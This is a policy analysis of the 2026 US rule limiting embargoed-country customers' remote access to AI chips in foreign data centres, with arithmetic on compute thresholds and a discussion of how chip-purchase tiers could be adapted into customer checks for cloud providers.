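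A low threshold also makes it harder for customers to get around the rule by dividing their rentals between operators. A Chinese developer that wanted 50,000 H100s would have to find 67 unlinked data centers willing to supply up to 757 each. BIS may have considered this, or it may have wanted a round number. BIS's technical staff may not have chosen the figure, since the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

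### Comparison with the small-purchase exception

The rental threshold is less than half the annual limit under the framework's small-purchase exception, but the two limits measure different things.

| | Small-purchase exception, 2025 | Remote access rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s | 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s |
| What counted | Chips that one corporate group received | Computing power that one data center, or a linked group, supplies |
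| Whose use counted | Buyers from outside the embargoed countries | Customers from embargoed countries |
| Period | Calendar year, then a new allowance | None, since the limit applies to the amount supplied at one time |
| Who had to keep count | The buyer | The data center operator, and any seller that knows of the service |
| Above the limit | License counted against a country cap | License judged case by case |

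Chips bought under the exception would have accumulated from year to year, but rented capacity does not accumulate. A data center at the threshold in 2027 will have no more room in 2029 unless a customer leaves.

The rental threshold applies to each data center, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators, and none would need a license if they had no other customers from embargoed countries. The company would have access to 15,000 H100s without setting up a shell company or lying to anyone. A buyer under the small-purchase exception could not have done this, because its purchases from all sellers were counted together. But the rented chips would be in 20 places, which makes them much less useful for training one large model, though still suitable for running finished models or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

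Under the remote access rule, the operator can count the chips it rents out, whereas sellers using the small-purchase exception had to rely on a customer's certificate. Like those sellers, though, the operator cannot see what the same customer gets elsewhere. BIS could fill this gap by requiring operators to report customers below the threshold, and then adding up each customer's chips across the reports.

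### Can BIS regulate remote access?

BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, so an operator could argue that an export agency has no authority to license it. BIS can reasonably answer that it has long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods, for example by forbidding their use in weapons programs, and that section 744.24 restricts the use of chips in a similar way. This answer is strongest for new shipments, where a seller needs BIS's permission for the chips themselves, and weakest for old chips and unchanged services.

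Congress may settle whether BIS can control remote access to chips. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend the export control law to remote access. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) expected this bill or a similar one to move forward. An operator could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, though not as proof, because legislators often write laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

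An operator would also struggle to get the question before a court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to ask for public comment first and from the usual route for challenging agency rules. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce relied on that act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. (Johnson describes the covered data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries, but the rule applies to data centers in any foreign country that serve companies from those countries.)

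### Early reactions and the comment deadline

Under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent chips below the threshold without a license, and officials may approve licenses above it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". He overstated its strictness when he said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS described the rule's aim more modestly as "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

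Most early criticism concerned the rule's reach more than the figure of 12 million. Four days before BIS released the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues supported some restrictions on China but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. After it took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, pointed to a large gap that still lets Chinese companies build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Without a license, a Chinese company could therefore have more computing power in Texas than it could rent in Japan.

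Nanos and colleagues also collected reports of disruption in Southeast Asia. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there, banks had put loans on hold, and data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The halted shipments probably have more to do with the new license requirement for sending chips to those countries than with the rental rule. The attempts to sell chips are better evidence that the rental rule matters, since an operator with a large Chinese tenant now has to get a license, lose the tenant or risk its future chip supply.

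Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. Comments are due on January 19, 2027, which is 29 days before existing services need their licenses, so many operators will have to decide how to count their customers before BIS has answered.

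## What carries over from tiers for chip buyers to tiers for cloud customers?

The framework's basic structure suits cloud customers fairly well. A government could ask little of small customers, review larger ones and demand verified security from the largest, measuring computing power in the same unit for every type of chip. Most of the details would have to change. A limit on purchases has no exact equivalent for rentals, because a buyer keeps a chip for years, while a cloud customer can rent thousands of chips for a month. Cloud providers can also measure a customer's use far better than chip sellers can, and they can cut the customer off.

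### Why copy the tiers?

Under the framework, a small buyer signed a certificate, a larger one went through an official review, and a company that wanted the most chips needed an outside security assessment. Cloud providers could follow the same pattern. A small customer would confirm its identity and promise not to use the chips for forbidden purposes. A larger one would explain its ownership and plans before getting more capacity, and the largest would have to show that it could protect its models from theft. Most customers would stay in the bottom tier, so officials and compliance staff could concentrate on the few larger ones.

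TPP also works as a measure for a cloud provider that rents out several generations of chips. A customer with 500 H100s and 100 GB300s has 13.9 million TPP, or about 880 H100-equivalents. Another with 600 of the older A100s has only 3 million. A limit on the number of chips would treat the two customers alike, because each has 600.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already started to ask about whole clusters in the framework. It told exporters of certain less sensitive chips to embargoed countries to report the combined total processing performance of the finished cluster and whether outsiders would use it through the cloud.

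People who write about cloud controls have cited the framework for reasons other than its purchase tiers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a limited step toward restricting cloud access. In April 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended keeping the framework's protections for model weights or, failing that, making customer checks for "frontier levels of compute usage" a condition of chip licenses. Three months later, CNAS (2025) cited the framework as a sign that Washington meant to protect its lead in AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) refers to the 2024 validated end user program, on which the framework built, as a precedent for making data centers keep inventories.

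### Proposals for checks at cloud providers

Researchers proposed volume thresholds for cloud customers before BIS published the framework. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the identity checks that banks run on their customers. The checks would apply to any cloud customer whose total use approached the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its real owners, ask what it wanted the chips for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile.

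Two months later, in a comment to BIS titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a higher threshold of 10^26 operations but added some monitoring below it. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the check. They would also tell the government every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region of the world. This comes close to a three-tier system, although the government would receive only regional totals for the bottom tier.

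*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies which records providers could use. For the few customers able to train frontier models, it points to the closer checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that regulators should inspect the providers' records.

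| Proposal | What triggers a check | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Total operations near the level of GPT-4 | Check of identity, owners and purpose |
| Heim and Egan | 10^26 operations, with earlier warnings | The same check, or loss of access |
| Tan | A compute threshold, with no figure | Compliance audit |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Chip-hours in a quarter, with no figure | Comparison of the stated purpose with the customer's business, and possibly an audit of its use |

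Most of these proposals would have providers measure use over a period, whereas the framework counted chips.

### Owning chips and renting them

The table shows how much computing a company could have done if it had bought the full small-purchase allowance every January and run all of its chips around the clock.

| Year | H100s owned | H100-hours available that year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,700 | 14.9 million |
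| Second | 3,400 | 29.8 million |
| Third | 5,100 | 44.7 million |

A renter with an allowance of 14.9 million H100-hours a year would match this buyer in the first year but have a third as much compute by the third. To keep the two equal, a government would have to raise the renter's allowance every year, even if the risk had not changed.

The difference between renting and owning is smaller for the largest customers. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s through the cloud. Those chips have about 540 million TPP, two-thirds of the framework's cap for a whole country. A customer that holds such a contract for five years has much of what an owner has, but can't move the chips.

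It is easier to verify how many chips a company owns than how it uses them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors can enforce a cap on owned chips by collecting declarations and then looking for hidden clusters. A rule about how companies use their chips requires evidence about the workloads. But a count of owned chips would miss Tencent's contract, because the Japanese provider, not Tencent, would declare the B200s.

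### The same allowance in a year or a month

The small-purchase limit of 1,700 H100s can be converted into an amount of use:

1,700 H100s × 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 14.9 million H100-hours

At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, this comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations:

14.9 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

BIS had put this in the lowest tier, even though, by CSIS's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, it is twice the level at which Egan and Heim wanted full customer checks to begin.

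A cloud customer could use the same amount in 30 days:

14.9 million H100-hours ÷ 720 hours ≈ 20,700 H100s

A buyer could not have bought the 20,700 H100s needed for this under the exception, because they have 328 million TPP, twelve times the annual limit. Cost would have stopped most buyers anyway. At the price Anthropic gave BIS, the chips would cost about $490 million, though the buyer would still own them after the month. Renting them for 30 days would cost about $75 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Renting therefore removes most of the cost that discourages buyers from short bursts of computing.

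A government could turn the allowance into a limit on either a customer's capacity (the number of chips it has at one time) or its total use over a year. Four hypothetical customers show the difference.

| Customer | H100s rented | Duration | H100-hours in the year | Over 1,700 H100s at once? | Over 14.9 million H100-hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 1,500 | All year | 13.1 million | No | No |
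| Drug company | 6,000 | 10 days | 1.4 million | Yes | No |
| AI developer | 20,000 | 30 days | 14.4 million | Yes | No |
| Video service | 2,500 | All year | 21.9 million | Yes | Yes |

Any customer that exceeds the annual limit also exceeds the capacity limit, because nobody can use more than 14.9 million H100-hours in a year without having more than 1,700 H100s at some point. The drug company and the AI developer exceed only the capacity limit. If the government lowered the annual limit to 5 million H100-hours, the hospital network would exceed the annual limit but not the capacity limit, and the drug company would still exceed only the capacity limit. A limit on total use therefore affects steady customers most, while a limit on capacity most affects customers that need a lot of chips briefly.

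The hospital network and the AI developer use nearly the same amount of computing. Either could come close to training a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, although the hospital would need the whole year and would have no chips left for its patients. The developer therefore matters much more if the worry is that a customer could train a model before anyone noticed. In a footnote, Avellar and Grunewald likewise treat total operations as relevant to thresholds for training runs and capacity as relevant to caps on what a provider may supply.

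Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both a customer's total compute over the year and the number of chips it uses at once. A developer could train a model for ten days with each of three providers in turn and use only a third of its annual limit at each. The total would look harmless to every provider, but the use of 20,700 chips at once would raise concern.

Proposals for international agreements often use both measures too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four set thresholds, and three of those limit both total operations and processing speed. In Aguirre's proposal, regulation begins at 10^25 total operations and at 10^18 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. Chips with that peak speed would reach the total in about nine and a half months at 40% utilization. Miotti's proposal sets the same total but a speed limit of 10^17 operations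 per second, or about 100 H100s, which would take almost eight years to reach the total. In practice, Miotti's speed limit would apply to many companies that never came near the total.

### When would the check take place?

An exporter usually has weeks to do the paperwork for a shipment, and the quantity stays the same once the chips have arrived. Cloud providers bill for on-demand chips by the hour or second. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s at night and 2,500 during the day would rise above 1,700 every morning. If it needed a new certificate each time, as buyers did for each order under the small-purchase exception, it would sign 365 a year. A simpler rule would assign the customer a tier based on its highest use in a quarter and keep it there until the next quarter.

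The warnings at 50% and 80% of the annual limit work well for steady customers but badly for those who use many chips in a short burst. With a limit of 14.9 million H100-hours, a customer running 1,700 H100s would take 73 days to go from the 80% warning to the limit. A customer running 20,700 would take six days, and one running 100,000 would take about 30 hours, which is very little time to investigate a chain of shell companies. For large rentals, the provider would have to make the check when the customer books the chips.

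That is practical because the largest rentals are rarely anonymous. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. But an official review like the one in the framework's middle tier could take longer than the rental. BIS gave itself 30 days to decide on universal status for a data center company, and the AI developer in the example would have finished by then. So regular customers would need advance approval for a certain capacity, to use whenever they liked.

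### What a provider can measure

A cloud provider's bill records the type of chip, the number and the hours, and providers seldom split one AI chip between customers. Avellar and Grunewald turn these records into operations with a formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

If the provider can't measure utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, it can assume a standard figure. A government would also have to decide whether idle chips count. Suppose a customer reserves 5,000 H100s for a year and leaves them idle half the time. It is billed for 43.8 million H100-hours but uses 21.9 million. Counting reserved hours is simpler and harder to dispute, though it overstates how much computing the customer has done.

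Heim and colleagues considered billing records difficult or impossible for customers to alter, while a customer could fake much of its identity information. A provider may therefore know a customer's volume more reliably than its identity. This is a good reason to use volume to trigger identity checks, though the checks themselves are harder to do reliably than measuring volume.

Cloud providers know less about what customers use the chips for. They normally don't look at customers' code or data, and some sell services designed to make this impossible. They can still see patterns in data traffic. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data with each other and sends little to the outside world, while a finished model sends a constant stream of answers to many users. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which software identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model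 was running. They warned that conditions in a commercial data center would be messier and that even a 5% error rate might be too high. If a provider wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless jobs, it would send the government 500 false reports.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main limitation of providers' records is that they don't show a customer's compute use with other providers. The AI developer could rent 1,600 H100s from each of 13 providers and stay below both limits at every one.

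Providers could remedy this by sharing data, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Heim and Egan suggested that providers report only to the government, or use a cryptographic method that reveals only which customers appear on both of two companies' lists. Avellar and Grunewald compare their proposal to the system American banks use to exchange information about suspected fraud. Any of these would match a customer's accounts only if providers recorded the same parent company for that customer.

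Reporting rules also have to be enforced. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers, and that what they happened to know about large customers was no substitute for one. The remote access rule has since required due diligence for foreign data centers, but mainly to find owners from embargoed countries.

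### Cutting a customer off

Egan and Heim's main argument for controlling the cloud is that exported chips "cannot be retracted", while a provider can stop a rental at any time. In their comment to BIS, they rated control over how chips are used after a sale as "none at this stage", which was largely true in 2023. The framework would have given BIS some control over the biggest buyers through inspections and usage rules, and Nvidia is now developing software to estimate where its chips are. But BIS could still only refuse more chips to an uncooperative owner, and could not switch off the ones already installed.

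A cloud provider can withdraw access, so it can approve a customer provisionally and keep monitoring them. If it approves the wrong customer, it can correct the mistake the same day, whereas a mistake about a chip buyer may last as long as the chips do. This is a reason for lighter checks at the start of a rental than at the sale of the same number of chips.

The advantage disappears once the customer has downloaded the trained model, because the customer keeps it even if the provider then ends the rental. Downloading one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The provider therefore has to act during the training run or limit download speeds.

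Cutting off an honest customer's cloud access can also do more harm than refusing to sell it more chips. A hospital that BIS turned down for a second order would still have its first 1,000 H100s. If a cloud provider suspended the hospital's account by mistake, the hospital would immediately lose all the computing power it rented from that provider. Heim and colleagues list milder steps, such as reducing the customer's capacity or stopping a single job. A cloud version of the framework would need rules on when a provider may take each step and how a customer can appeal.

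### Security at the top

The framework's highest tier was for companies that owned or operated data centers. Many of its conditions concerned buildings and machines, so they make no sense for a cloud customer that has neither. For example, a company renting 50,000 H100s doesn't control the design of the server room, including whether it has windows.

Security duties would have to be divided between the cloud provider and its customers. According to Heim and colleagues, providers normally protect the premises, hardware and network, while customers protect their data and control their own employees' access. A government could therefore certify the provider once and ask each large customer only about the customer's share, such as who can copy the trained model's weights. The framework's limits on how fast weights could leave a data center would carry over well, since the provider runs the network.

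A university or start-up could rely on its provider's certification, which would be much cheaper than getting validated status itself. Certification might also steer large customers toward the biggest cloud companies, which could get certified most easily. Ordinary commercial security would not be enough. Heim and colleagues thought it adequate against opportunistic attackers but "almost certainly inadequate" against hackers working for a government.

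### Does volume pick out the right customers?

Skeptics object that some of the most dangerous work needs little computing power. Egan and Heim conceded this in 2023, when specialized models that raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons already fell well below their threshold. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

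Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. One international proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would start regulation at 16 H100s, which would cost $80 an hour to rent at Heim and Egan's price. A tier that began there would probably cover thousands of university groups and small companies, and someone who downloaded a dangerous model could still run it on fewer than 16 chips.

Screening by volume also flags large customers that pose little danger. BIS accepted this when it exempted commercial recommender systems from the remote access rule. To avoid burdening streaming and data storage, Tan suggests that the government could limit cloud controls to the advanced chips that such services don't need. This would spare most ordinary cloud customers, but not those that need advanced chips for harmless work.

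The burden of screening is easiest to justify for the largest customers. Heim and Egan estimate that a customer performing 10^26 operations would spend about $350 million, so a thorough background check would add almost nothing to its costs. At 1,700 H100s, many more customers are harmless, and a delay of several weeks may matter more to them than the fee.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis which holds that customer checks need not depend on compute thresholds, because the information that matters is about identity and intent. Banks combine the two approaches. They identify every customer, however small, and use the $10,000 threshold to decide when to file an additional report. A cloud provider could similarly check sanctions lists for every customer that rents advanced chips and use volume to decide which customers to examine more closely. A small group with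 a clean record would still get through, but low volume alone would not exempt a customer from screening.

### Which design choices transfer?

The power to revise the limits is the design choice that carries over best. A new rental limit can apply to every customer from the day it takes effect, whereas a lower purchase limit from BIS would have affected only future sales. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews that could move the threshold down as training became more efficient, or up as society learned to manage the risks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying it to the amount of computing power produced each year. That would stop the number of customers under review from growing with the industry, but a model that was dangerous at 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold as production rose.

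| Design choice in the framework | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More checks for larger quantities | Yes | Few customers reach the top, and providers already deal with them individually |
| Unit: TPP for all chips | With changes | It measures capacity well, but a limit on use has to include hours |
| Who is counted: the parent company that owns the chips | With changes | Subsidiaries should still share a limit, but renters own no chips, so the count must follow whoever controls the account, including a reseller's customers |
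| Period: calendar year | No | Rented capacity does not build up, and a customer could run one large job across New Year with two allowances; highest capacity and a rolling total would work better |
| Timing: a certificate for each order | No | Capacity can change every hour, so checks belong at sign-up and at each move to a higher tier |
| Who reports: the buyer certifies its total and the seller forwards the certificate | With changes | The provider can measure use itself, but someone has to add up accounts at different providers |
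| What lifts the limit: a license within a country cap | No | A Polish customer can use chips in Germany, so a cap on chips in Poland does not limit it |
| What lifts the limit: validated status | With changes | The provider can prove that the site is secure, and the customer that it controls access to its models |
| Updates: annual review | Yes | New limits can apply to existing customers, though they need notice if they depend on the service |
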